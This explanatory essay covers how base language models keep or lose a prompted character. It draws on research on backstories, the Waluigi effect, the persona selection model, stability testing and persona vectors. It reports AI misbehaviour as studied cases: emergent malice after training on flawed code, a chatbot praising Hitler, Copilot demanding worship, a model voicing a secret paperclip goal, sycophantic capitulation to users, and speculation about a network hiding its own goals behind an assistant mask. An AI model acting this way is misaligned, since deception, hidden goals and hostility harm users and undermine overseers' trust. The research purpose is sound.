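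A fiction writer informally tested this by giving language models a 300-word description of the main character of a story in progress and telling them to respond as she would. The description mentioned that she was half French, and in her first reply the character started talking about wine and cheese for no apparent reason. The writer then put the full story in the prompt, which worked much better, even in situations far removed from the plot.

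The trial covered one character, and the person who invented her judged the results without scoring them. The models were probably instruct models, since the writer used a commercial service and gave them instructions. The writer noticed that some role-play bots on Character.ai do well with descriptions of about the same length. Most of those bots play characters from films, games or books, so the training data probably contains plenty of fiction about those characters. An invented beekeeper needs a fuller description than Batman, because the model has already learned about Batman and only needs a reminder.

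Moon and colleagues tested life stories, or backstories, on a larger scale. Earlier researchers had usually listed a person's traits in the prompt, as questions and answers, a short biography or a description addressed to "you". Moon and colleagues instead put a backstory before questions from three national Pew Research Center surveys and compared the personas' answers with those of real respondents. The distribution of answers matched the human one up to 18% better than with the older methods, and measures of consistency improved by up to 27%.

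Both figures are best cases. Moon and colleagues also selected backstories whose narrators resembled the survey's respondents and added the respondents' demographic details to the text, so the results support combining a story with a list of traits more clearly than using a story alone. The results also show how well a group of characters resembles a population, not whether one character stays the same through a long conversation.

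Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, replaced the single request with an interview. Base models answered a fixed set of open-ended questions one at a time, with all the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. The resulting backstories averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000. They tested whether a persona answers as a member of a group would, or as outsiders imagine a member would, using surveys in which American Democrats and Republicans judge each other, often wrongly.

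The interviews brought the answers up to 87% closer to the human ones. Further tests showed that both the length and the consistency of the backstory mattered. Kang, Moon and colleagues also cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that a demographic label alone tends to produce text that resembles how outsiders talk about the group. If so, a one-line description may produce a stereotype because much of the text containing such labels comes from people outside the group. *Anamnesis* (2026) presents an open platform that still uses this method, generating backstories and putting survey questions to the resulting personas.

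### Six ways to lose a character

The outputs in the table are invented. The prompt introduces Colin as a beekeeper who refuses to use pesticides, and a visitor then asks whether he ever sprays his garden. A reply in character might be "No, I never spray. It could hurt the bees, so I put up with slugs eating my lettuce."

| Failure | What the model writes next | What may have caused it |
|---|---|---|
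| Stereotype | "Bless you, no! My bees are my little babies, and a spoonful of honey cures everything." | The prompt gave little beyond his hobby |
| Takes over the other speaker | "Never have. Visitor: Not even for the slugs? Colin: Not even for them." | Transcripts continue with the next question |
| Narrator | "Colin laughed and wiped his hands on his overalls. He had been expecting that one." | Fiction mixes speech with description |
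| Forum commenter | "Lovely interview. Does anyone know if he delivers to Scotland?" | Web pages often have comments under an interview |
| Stock AI line | "As an AI, I don't have a garden, but I can suggest some safe products." | The training text includes chatbot output |
| Reversed values | "Between you and me, I spray everything. The bees are for show." | Stories often reveal a character's secret |

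Kang, Moon and colleagues found several of these failures in output from base models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. The generated interviews included comments from other speakers, repeated questions, metadata and computer code, and some interviewees began asking the questions as well as answering them. One output credited a user of the sound library Freesound for the hurdy-gurdy sounds, as a podcast might at its end.

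A model can slip out of character without changing its voice. Kang, Moon and colleagues give the example of a narrator who grew up in California but later claims to have always lived in a different state. Neither statement is wrong on its own, so someone who reads only the latest reply will miss the contradiction.

Stereotyped personas can also be harmful. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot on the social network X began praising Hitler. According to Understanding AI, the company blamed an unauthorized change that added several instructions, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Understanding AI suggests that the chatbot took on a cartoonishly evil persona instead of a mainstream conservative one. The fiction writer mentioned above later gave the base version of Llama 3.1 part of xAI's published instructions, with the bot renamed, and got similar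 answers. But the prompt also included sample dialogues based on X users' replies to a post by Elon Musk, some of them offensive, so the instructions alone may not have been enough to produce those answers.

Stock lines about being an AI are most likely when the prompt mentions an AI, as in Teeple's ANIMA system, which gave a standard denial that it was alive. Marks and colleagues report a related case with an instruct model, Claude Opus 4. When they began its private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". They consider it extremely unlikely that any part of Claude's training encouraged this goal, so they conclude that the model drew it from writing about AI disasters, where an AI obsessed with paperclips is a familiar example. A label such as "Colin:" is therefore safer than "Assistant:" for a human character.

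### How a chance slip can grow

The model's own output counts as evidence about the character, just as the prompt does. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that the text comes from the intended Colin rather than a rival character, perhaps a man who only pretends to love bees. Suppose also that the intended Colin produces an out-of-character line 10% of the time and the rival 30%. Each such line then divides the odds by three. The table uses these invented numbers to show how each out-of-character line affects the next line.

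| Slips so far, in a row | Odds for the intended character | Its probability | Chance that the next line is a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 12% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 25% |

Even the intended character sometimes slips by chance. Once a slip is in the text, it makes the next one more likely, and after three in a row the rival has the larger share. With these numbers, the chance that the first three lines are all slips is only about 0.4% (0.12 × 0.15 × 0.20). Each line in character raises the odds of the intended character, but only by a factor of about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7), so it takes between four and five such lines to offset one slip.

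A model that followed Bayes's rule exactly would not drift on average. Here, the first line lowers the probability of the intended Colin from 0.90 to 0.75 in 12% of runs and raises it to about 0.92 in the other 88%, which averages to 0.90. But even this model could drift steadily if the other speaker kept adding evidence for the rival. Understanding AI explains slips in chatbots in basically the same way, with one out-of-character reply making the next more likely.

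### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model in February 2026 to explain how AI assistants behave. They argue that pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Like an author, the network has to work out what each character wants. In a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and the fact that Linda doesn't know it.

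Post-training then works like further evidence. Each training example gives more weight to the possible assistants that would have given that reply and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it. The theory doesn't claim that the assistant is a single fixed character, that the model always stays in character or that post-training teaches nothing new.

Much of the evidence comes from cases where training in one narrow area changed a model's general character. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, wrote that the United States had 38 states. These results make sense if training selects a kind of person, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the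 nineteenth century. The model did not become malicious in general when the training prompts openly asked for flawed code.

Assistants' behaviour provides other evidence. They sometimes talk about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that models represent the assistant in much the same way as other characters they learned about in pre-training.

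One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly would also have fit the theory. A defender replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that archaic bird names could hardly suggest a present-day speaker. The reply is persuasive about the bird names, but a prediction made before the experiment would have been stronger evidence for the theory.

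Most of this evidence comes from models after post-training, so it supports the claim about base models only indirectly. Marks and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless task and a harmful one, then had the models complete the message with the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. This fits the idea that a base model has no preferences of its own about what happens to its characters. It also suggests that post-training does more than select a character for the assistant's replies, because the preference affected words attributed to the user.

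Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain an assistant's behaviour. At one extreme, the network might have goals of its own and use the assistant as a mask. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator whose characters have all the goals. Between these, a simple learned mechanism might determine which persona appears. They also consider that the model could be simulating a whole story, in which a helpful character becomes corrupted because that fits the plot.

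The last possibility probably matters most to someone prompting a base model. Even a detailed description of Colin as a kindly beekeeper doesn't establish what kind of story he is in, and if the model continues it as a crime novel, he may turn out to be the poisoner.

Sometimes the persona disappears. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots told to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produced text that resembled pre-training data. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code, and it continued with a Python script. If this can happen after extensive training as an assistant, we should expect it more often in a base model given only a few lines of setup.

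### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo's March 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* proposes an explanation for reversed values. Nardo claims that setting a model up to have a desirable trait makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

Nardo gives three reasons and treats them as versions of the same idea. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. Specifying a character mostly means picking out its traits, and reversing them then takes very little extra information. Finally, stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits. In the essay's example, Bob is told in the prompt that he hates croissants, and he agrees with patriotic enthusiasm. Someone who read this on the first page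 of a novel might well suspect that Bob secretly loves them.

In the essay, Nardo also makes the stronger conjecture that reversals are permanent. One line in praise of croissants rules out the sincere Bob, but a pretending Bob can never be ruled out because he can say anything the sincere one would. Nardo infers that a long enough conversation will end with the pretender. The evidence is a set of conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and was never seen to become polite again. These were selected examples from a finished product, so they show little about how often a base model's character reverses.

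A later case shows why such examples are hard to interpret. Understanding AI describes a message from February 2024 in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. Copilot responded by demanding obedience. The message had described a tyrant, so the response can be explained without assuming that the model had a hidden opposite, even though it looks like a helpful assistant turning into one.

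Readers also challenged the argument about permanence, on the grounds that each line in character is evidence against a pretender. Suppose a sincere character always writes A, a pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Every A then doubles the odds in favour of the sincere character. After ten of them, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance of ever seeing a B has fallen to about 0.1%. Measured from the start, that chance is 50%, the same as the pretender's starting share, however long the conversation lasts.

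Another reader defended the conjecture on the grounds that a model's context is limited. If the context held only the last ten lines, the odds would never exceed 1,024 to 1, and each new line would have about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B. Half the runs that reached those odds would reverse within about 1,400 more lines. But each line added to the context halves the chance of a B on any new line, and current models' contexts hold far more than ten lines.

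Nardo accepted the point about limited text but conceded that a reversal isn't inevitable, because the output can also get stuck, for example by repeating one word forever. A reversal also may not be permanent. Another comment noted that there are stories in which a character turns bad and then good again, though they are less common.

A reply from September 2023, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, questions whether a character has an exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a character that always gives the same nonsense reply has no obvious opposite. The reply also argues that the effect shouldn't apply to simple traits. A model has already learned what "kind" and "unkind" mean, so asking for a kind character doesn't make an unkind one easier to produce. It adds that the likelihood of a reversal is a separate question from how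 skilled the reversed character would be at behaving badly.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Waluigi effect as an established observation and proposes a formal mechanism for it. It represents a model as a combination of several personas and examines how they change when the whole model is constrained. Such a mechanism can show how a reversal might happen, but not how often prompted characters reverse rather than fail in other ways. Until someone measures that frequency, the Waluigi effect is best treated as a conjecture, and reversal as one of several possible ways a character can fail.

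### Keeping the character in place

The most direct remedy is to give the model more evidence of who the character is. The base model can write much of it by answering simple interview questions as the character, while the user keeps the answers that fit. Incidents are better evidence than praise. A story about Colin losing two hives after a neighbour sprayed some roses makes the model less likely to have Colin spray his own garden, and it gives him a reason for his views. The story has to be consistent, since any contradiction is evidence for a second character. More text also doesn't guarantee that the character will stay consistent on subjects the text leaves out.

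Exaggerated praise in a prompt can make a model's answers worse. Nardo compares a prompt that describes Alice as smart and honest with one that describes Jane as perfectly honest and all-good, with an IQ of 9,000. Jane may give worse answers because such descriptions occur mostly in fiction, where supposed geniuses often make foolish mistakes. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't solve the problem, because the model may read that sentence as part of the fiction. Nardo argues this rather than testing it, but describing a character in terms that a truthful writer might use has no downside.

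A reminder near the end of the prompt can offset some of the evidence from earlier slips. In the example with the odds, a reminder that is three times as likely under the intended Colin as under the alternative cancels one slip and raises his probability from 0.75 back to 0.90. With a base model, the reminder should fit the kind of document the model is continuing. In an interview, the visitor could say, "You told me you lost two hives to your neighbour's spray," which is more natural than an order to stay in character. As with other requests, a positive reminder is safer than a ban. This advice is based on the arithmetic, so it has to be tested on the model in use. If the visitor repeats the reminder before every reply, the model may start copying it.

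Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer. If the 12% chance of a slip depended on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce it to about 2%. But a low temperature also makes the model more likely to choose the most typical value for every trait the prompt leaves open, so the character can become a consistent stereotype, and the text is more likely to loop. Moon et al. and Kang, Moon et al. both generated backstories at a temperature of 1 because they wanted varied people. A lower temperature makes more sense once a long backstory specifies most of the character's traits.

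The last remedy is to discard answers that break character and generate new ones. Kang, Moon and colleagues had a second model, such as Gemini 2.0 or GPT-4o, check every answer before it was added to the interview. It rejected only answers with factual contradictions or text that clearly didn't belong in the interview, such as code or a reversal of the speakers' roles. The base model then tried again. The earlier method had relied on people to find such faults. With the automatic check, the researchers could produce about 40,000 backstories.

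Checking each line and regenerating those that slip out of character takes little extra computation when slips are fairly rare. With a 12% chance of a slip and a perfect check, each accepted line takes an average of 1.14 attempts. A check that catches four slips out of five still reduces their share of the accepted lines to under 3%. If a slip gets through and somebody notices it later, the best repair is to delete it and everything after it, then continue from there. Removing only the slip leaves later lines that may have built on it.

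A check can catch a stray piece of code much more easily than a mild stereotype. Kang, Moon and colleagues did not make their checker strict enough to judge the opinions in an answer, because such a checker would itself be an instruct model and might reject the lines that make a character sound unlike an assistant.

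## Measuring how stable a character is

One good conversation with Colin, the invented beekeeper, shows little about how reliably a model can play him. Another run from the same prompt may produce a different character, and in a longer run the model may stop playing Colin halfway through. A useful test measures these problems separately, because a fuller description helps when runs differ from each other, while reminders and line-by-line checks help when the character changes during a run. Researchers can also look inside the network for signs of a character, which shows whether the model has learned what such a character is like, but not whether it will play him consistently.

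### A test with repeated runs

The test has four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the decoding parameters and the questions that the other speaker will ask.
2. Draw 50 or more continuations, without discarding or repairing any.
3. Score every reply for the character's traits, for who is speaking and for coherence.
4. Report the differences between runs separately from the changes along each run.

The visitor needs a script because an improvised question could push Colin out of character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that, in conversations with instruct models, the user's latest message was the main influence on how far a model moved from its usual assistant character. Colin will also sound gruffer about pesticides than about honey whenever he is asked, so each question should come early in some runs and late in others.

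Stability should be measured at the temperature intended for actual use. A temperature of 0 hides the differences between runs, so the character looks consistent even if the prompt would fit many different characters.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide a workable method for scoring traits in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They sampled ten continuations of each of 20 neutral prompts and used GPT-4.1-mini to score each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. They also compared its scores with human ratings and with those of a second judge model. The coherence score matters with a base model because it helps distinguish a reply that turns into computer code from one that expresses Colin's character only mildly. A test of stability has to count incoherent replies as failures rather than leave them out.

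To find out who was speaking, Lu and colleagues asked models questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" A judge model then labelled each reply as coming from an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical voice, with further labels for unclear cases. For Colin, the labels could be Colin, the visitor, a narrator, a forum commenter, an AI and someone else. Lu and colleagues also asked "Are you a large language model?", which is a bad question for testing a human character because it makes a base model more likely to produce text about AI. Listing the facts that Colin states about himself also helps the judge catch contradictions between replies.

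The table below uses invented scores for Colin's gruffness, from 0 to 100, to show why a single figure for variation isn't enough. Each cell gives the scores at the start, middle and end of a run.

| What happens | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different man each time | 30, 30, 30 | 50, 50, 50 | 70, 70, 70 |
| The same man, slowly softening | 70, 50, 30 | 70, 50, 30 | 70, 50, 30 |
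| No settled character | 30, 70, 50 | 50, 30, 70 | 70, 50, 30 |

Every row contains the same nine scores, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 16. To tell the rows apart, we can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + difference due to the run + difference due to the position + remainder

The squared deviations from 50 add up to 2,400 in each row. In the first row, all of this comes from differences between runs, and in the second, all of it comes from differences between positions. In the third row, all of it is the remainder.

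Scoring the same replies twice would show whether part of a large remainder comes from an inconsistent judge. The remainder can also include changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in the average. If one Colin goes from 30 to 70 and another from 70 to 30, the average stays at 50, although each has changed by 40 points. The results should therefore include the average size of the change within a run as well as the average change.

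Fifty runs give only a rough estimate. If the model stops playing Colin in six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 24%. Scoring more replies from the same runs narrows this range only slightly. Runs that end early also need to be counted, or the scores for late positions will come only from the runs that lasted.

### Why questionnaires suit base models badly

A personality questionnaire, in which people rate how well a series of statements describes them, looks like a quicker method. Researchers often give the same statements to language models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave base models a five-point scale, one statement and an instruction to reply with only a number. The prompt ended with "My rating is" so that a number was the natural continuation.

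When a model rates statements about its character from 1 to 5, each answer is a single digit. The digit contains none of the character's voice, and it may depend more on which digits are common on such forms than on the statement. A model that wrote "4" after every statement would look perfectly stable. If half of the statements for each trait described its opposite, the scoring would turn those 4s into 2s, and the model would average 3 on every trait.

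A larger problem is that the model rates each statement in a separate run. Unless the prompt describes one person in detail, the model may answer as one imagined person when rating the statement about being talkative and as another when rating the statement about being shy. The combined ratings may then not describe any one person. Separate ratings also can't show whether a character changes over the course of a text.

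Han and colleagues gave two questionnaires to six base models and their instruct versions. The Big Five Inventory covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other questionnaire covers self-regulation, roughly a person's self-control and persistence with goals. The base models were two Llama models (with 3 and 8 billion parameters), two Qwen2.5 models (with 1.5 and 7 billion), the first version of Mistral 7B, and Olmo 2 7B. Each model rated every statement three times for each combination of three prompts and three temperatures, or 27 times in total.

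To compare the variation, they used Levene's test, which compares how far scores lie from the middle of their own group. Instruct models varied significantly less on five of the six traits, but the difference for agreeableness was not significant (p = 0.54). The size of the reduction is less certain because the paper's introduction gives 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60% to 66%.

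The instruct models' self-ratings were also higher in openness and agreeableness and lower in neuroticism. In Han and colleagues' logistic regression, with the other traits held constant, one extra standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds that the scores came from an instruct model by about 4.4 (e^1.48). Han and colleagues mistakenly report the coefficient, 1.48, as a difference in openness of about 1.5 standard deviations.

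The greater variation among base models is to be expected, because none of the three prompts described a particular person. One was empty, and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". A base model can continue such prompts as many different respondents, who should disagree with each other. The experiment gives good evidence that instruct models have a default way of describing themselves and base models don't, but it doesn't show how well a base model would keep to a character that the prompt described in detail.

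### What a character says and what it does

Steady self-descriptions are also weak evidence of steady behaviour. Han and colleagues tested 12 instruct models on five behavioural measures, using the six small models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure risk-taking, they had the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where a bad card would cost points and end play. To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

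Only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all associations, significant or not, the largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

When the prompt told models that they were agreeable, supportive and compassionate, they rated themselves as much more agreeable. But the persona had a small effect on how often they gave in to the user, and that effect was inconsistent across three wordings of the persona.

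Human patterns may be the wrong standard here, since a compassionate character has no obvious reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma. Han and colleagues also did not run the behavioural tasks on base models. But their warning applies to any test of a persona. Colin may rate himself as highly devoted to bees and still spray his roses with insecticide. A better test would put him in a situation where he has to act, for example by having the visitor offer him a free can of insecticide, and score what he does.

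### How a persona vector works

At each layer, a network's activations for a token form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for cruel replies lie mostly to one side of the points for harmless ones, an arrow from the harmless average to the cruel average gives a direction for cruelty, which is an example of a persona vector.

The usual method comes from work by Chen and colleagues in 2025 on instruct models. The researchers write some prompts that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite, and the model responds to both. A judge model removes the responses that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over the remaining responses of each sort and subtract:

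v = average with the trait − average with its opposite

If a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for cruel replies and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the vector would be (4, 0), because only the first number varies with cruelty.

Subtraction shows only that the activations differ. To find out whether the direction affects the output, researchers use steering, which adds the vector to the activations h while the model writes:

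h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. If μ is 50 and c is 0.2, every token's activations move by 10 in the chosen direction. If the text then becomes crueller even though the prompt contains nothing cruel, the direction influences what the model writes.

Chen and colleagues used a system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before the conversation, to elicit traits. Base models are not trained to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used third-person descriptions instead. Their prompt described a man called Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm", rather than ordering the model to be evil. They turned the user's question about a lost wallet into a situation in which Alex finds his neighbour's wallet, which a base model can continue as a story.

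### Vectors from early in pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 versions of Olmo 3 7B that its developers had saved during pre-training. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They could extract working vectors within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The representations may form even earlier, because the method needs coherent text and the earliest versions of the model couldn't write it.

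The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour barely worked at the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that crude malice is simple and common online, while humour requires a better command of language.

The early vectors also differed considerably from the final ones. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) started at about 0.3 and rose as training continued. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished instruct model. This fits the persona selection model, the view that post-training works with characters the base model can already produce. The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

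A vector can steer well even when the character is unreliable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also recorded the pass rate at each stage, which is the share of responses that showed the trait when the prompt called for it. Vectors from stages with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as vectors from later stages.

The filter in the method helps explain this. Suppose one version of a model plays an evil Alex in 20 of 100 responses and a later version does so in 90. The researchers compute each vector only from the responses that pass the filter, so both vectors may point in much the same direction. But the earlier version still fails to play an evil Alex in 80 of 100 responses, so a model can represent a character well without playing it consistently.

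The four traits are also much simpler than a whole person. Colin has a hobby, a history and a set of opinions, so no single direction for humour or rudeness would identify him.

### The direction towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues used a similar subtraction to find a direction for the Assistant, the default character of an instruct model. They had instruct models play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They subtracted the average across all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies.

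To see what this direction means before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The base models received only openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", without instructions or dialogue. The researchers drew 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized the completions in a few words and then sorted them into categories.

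Steering towards the Assistant made both base models continue more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with religious or spiritual callings. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers mentioned fewer outgoing and anxious traits, while Llama's mentioned fewer creative and curious ones.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant grew mostly out of helpful human characters and acquired its identity as an AI later. Their test had limited ability to support a different conclusion, because the opening "My job is to" suggests a person with a job, and the categories for the speaker's purpose included pastors, estate agents and pet owners but none specifically for an AI. However, the researchers chose the categories after summarizing the completions, so AI speakers were probably rare.

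They also gave the base Gemma model the texts that the instruct model had written in its various roles. The main directions along which the roles differed were nearly the same in the two models, so the base model distinguished the roles when reading finished text. Reading a ghost's lines is easier than continuing to write as a ghost, because every line the model reads is already in character.

### Recognizing one's own text

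Keeping to a character might be easier for a model that treated its earlier lines differently from text that somebody else supplied. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that instruct models recognize when they are producing their own text and base models don't. By recognition they mean a change in how certain the model's predictions are, which they measure by entropy:

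H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens.

Because chat replies may simply be more predictable than web pages, G. and Lindsey had five instruct models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the instruct version's answers as on the other models' answers.

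That comparison was not quite fair to the base model, because the instruct version had written the Llama answers. A separate test of Olmo 3 32B avoided this problem by having each version of the model read text it had generated itself. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. After the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, the model was more certain about its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between answers, the effect appeared in other formats too. Post-training does not always produce the effect, which was essentially absent in instruct models with about 2 billion parameters.

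The two sorts of model also differ in how their certainty develops as they write. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. For a token drawn at a temperature of 1, the expected surprise equals the entropy H. G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to a fixed text and found that the entropy changed roughly as follows:

change in H ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

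Surprising tokens made the next prediction less certain, and unsurprising ones made it more certain. For the base model, β was close to zero, so its certainty stayed about the same after a token of average surprise. For the instruct model in chat format, β was strongly negative, so its certainty rose even after such a token.

A low temperature has a similar effect in base models, because it selects unsurprising tokens. The base version of Llama became steadily more certain as it wrote at low temperatures, but its certainty stayed about level at a temperature of 1. Growing certainty is poor evidence that a character has settled, because the model may only be starting to repeat itself.

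In another experiment, G. and Lindsey directly measured variation between runs. They wrote eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and drew 50 completions of each. For all eight, the instruct model chose the same topic much more often than the base model did. They then supplied the first few words of an answer about one topic, such as "Haggis is". The instruct model became less certain than when the prompt had asked about that topic, presumably because it had been likely to choose a different one. The base model became more certain, probably because the opening narrowed a wide range of possible topics.

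The same thing happened in the game of 20 questions, where the system had not chosen an object at the start. It also suggests that a few supplied words can work so well with a base model because they settle a choice the model would otherwise make at random. Colin's first reply probably settles such a choice too.

Instruct models can sometimes report in words whether they wrote a text. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could often detect when someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They traced this ability to a different mechanism from the change in entropy and did not test it in the base model.

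Such reports depend heavily on the character the model is playing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written certain one-sentence summaries of news articles. As the ordinary Assistant, the model gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own summaries, and it was similarly confident about summaries the base model had written. It gave only 5% for summaries it had written while playing a pirate. As the pirate, it gave a probability of 97% that it had written a dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 30% for the pirate's. Asking a model whether it is still the same speaker is therefore a bad way to test for stability.

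### Telling which part has failed

Small error rates add up over a long text, as they do over the steps of a task, even when a model represents a character well. If Colin has a 3% chance of slipping in each reply, independent of the others, only 54% of 20-reply runs will be free of slips. The 3% is hypothetical. None of the experiments above followed a detailed character through a long text written by a base model, so they don't show what rate is typical.

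Someone with access to the model's probabilities can use the earlier method for scoring answers to find out whether the character was missing from the start or was lost on the way. They write two replies of similar length to the visitor's question about spraying, one that Colin would give and one that he wouldn't, and compare their probabilities right after the prompt. Then they put the same question at the end of several long runs and compare the two replies again.

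If Colin's reply is only twice as likely as the other at the start, the prompt probably contains too little information about him, or the model has learned too little about people like him, and reminders won't help much. If his reply is 50 times as likely at the start but only twice as likely after 20 exchanges, the text in between has weakened the character, so it makes sense to check the earliest reply that doesn't sound like him. If the ratio is still 50 to 1 at the end and the runs keep failing, the cause is probably something else, such as a missing stop string that lets the model write the visitor's lines as well.

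## What training on instructions repairs and what remains

A good prompt can get an answer from a base model, but the prompt must be included with every request, and its effect may weaken when the user asks a follow-up question. Further training changes the model's weights so that it answers by default.

There is little reason to use instruction tuning if a few demonstrations are enough for one narrow kind of request. It makes more sense when requests vary a lot, conversations go on for several turns, or each answer has to meet several conditions. If the model clearly attempts the task but gets it wrong, a small amount of tuning probably won't help, because the model lacks the ability rather than the habit of answering. For most people, the practical choice is whether to switch to the instruct version of the same model, which its developer has already trained.

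### What each kind of training changes

Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, but on a collection of requests with good answers. Developers usually count only the errors on the answer, so training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ log P(tₖ | request, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, including the token that ends the turn. After enough varied examples, an answer becomes likely after a bare request, without "Q:" and "A:", and the model learns to stop when it has finished. This addresses the most basic failures, such as continuing a worksheet or writing the other speaker's next line.

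Training on instructions is less suited to fixing responses that drop a condition of the request. If a request sets a limit of 50 words and the model writes 80, its main mistake is not ending its turn in time, and that decision makes up only a small part of the training loss. The model also learns from answers somebody else wrote, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

Learning from human preferences grades whole answers instead. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

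P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets a similar result from the compared pairs without a separate reward model. If graders consistently prefer lists of flightless birds that include each bird's home, training will make the model less likely to leave the homes out, but it won't help with a condition that graders overlook.

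In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used both kinds of training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for the first stage and ranked the model's outputs for the second. Human graders preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Since 50% would mean no preference, the examples closed about 40% of the gap. Graders also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often and missed the instruction altogether less often.

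Those comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Current base models often see questions paired with answers during mid-training, so they probably start closer to their instruct versions than GPT-3 did.

### How much has to be taught?

Some researchers think that instruction tuning teaches a model very little. In the 2023 LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues found that about 1,000 well-chosen examples could be enough to tune a model. They proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which, as Zhao and colleagues summarize it, is that a model gets all its capabilities from pre-training and fine-tuning only makes them easier to use in conversation. The token comparison behind URIAL fits this view, because base and chat models agreed closely.

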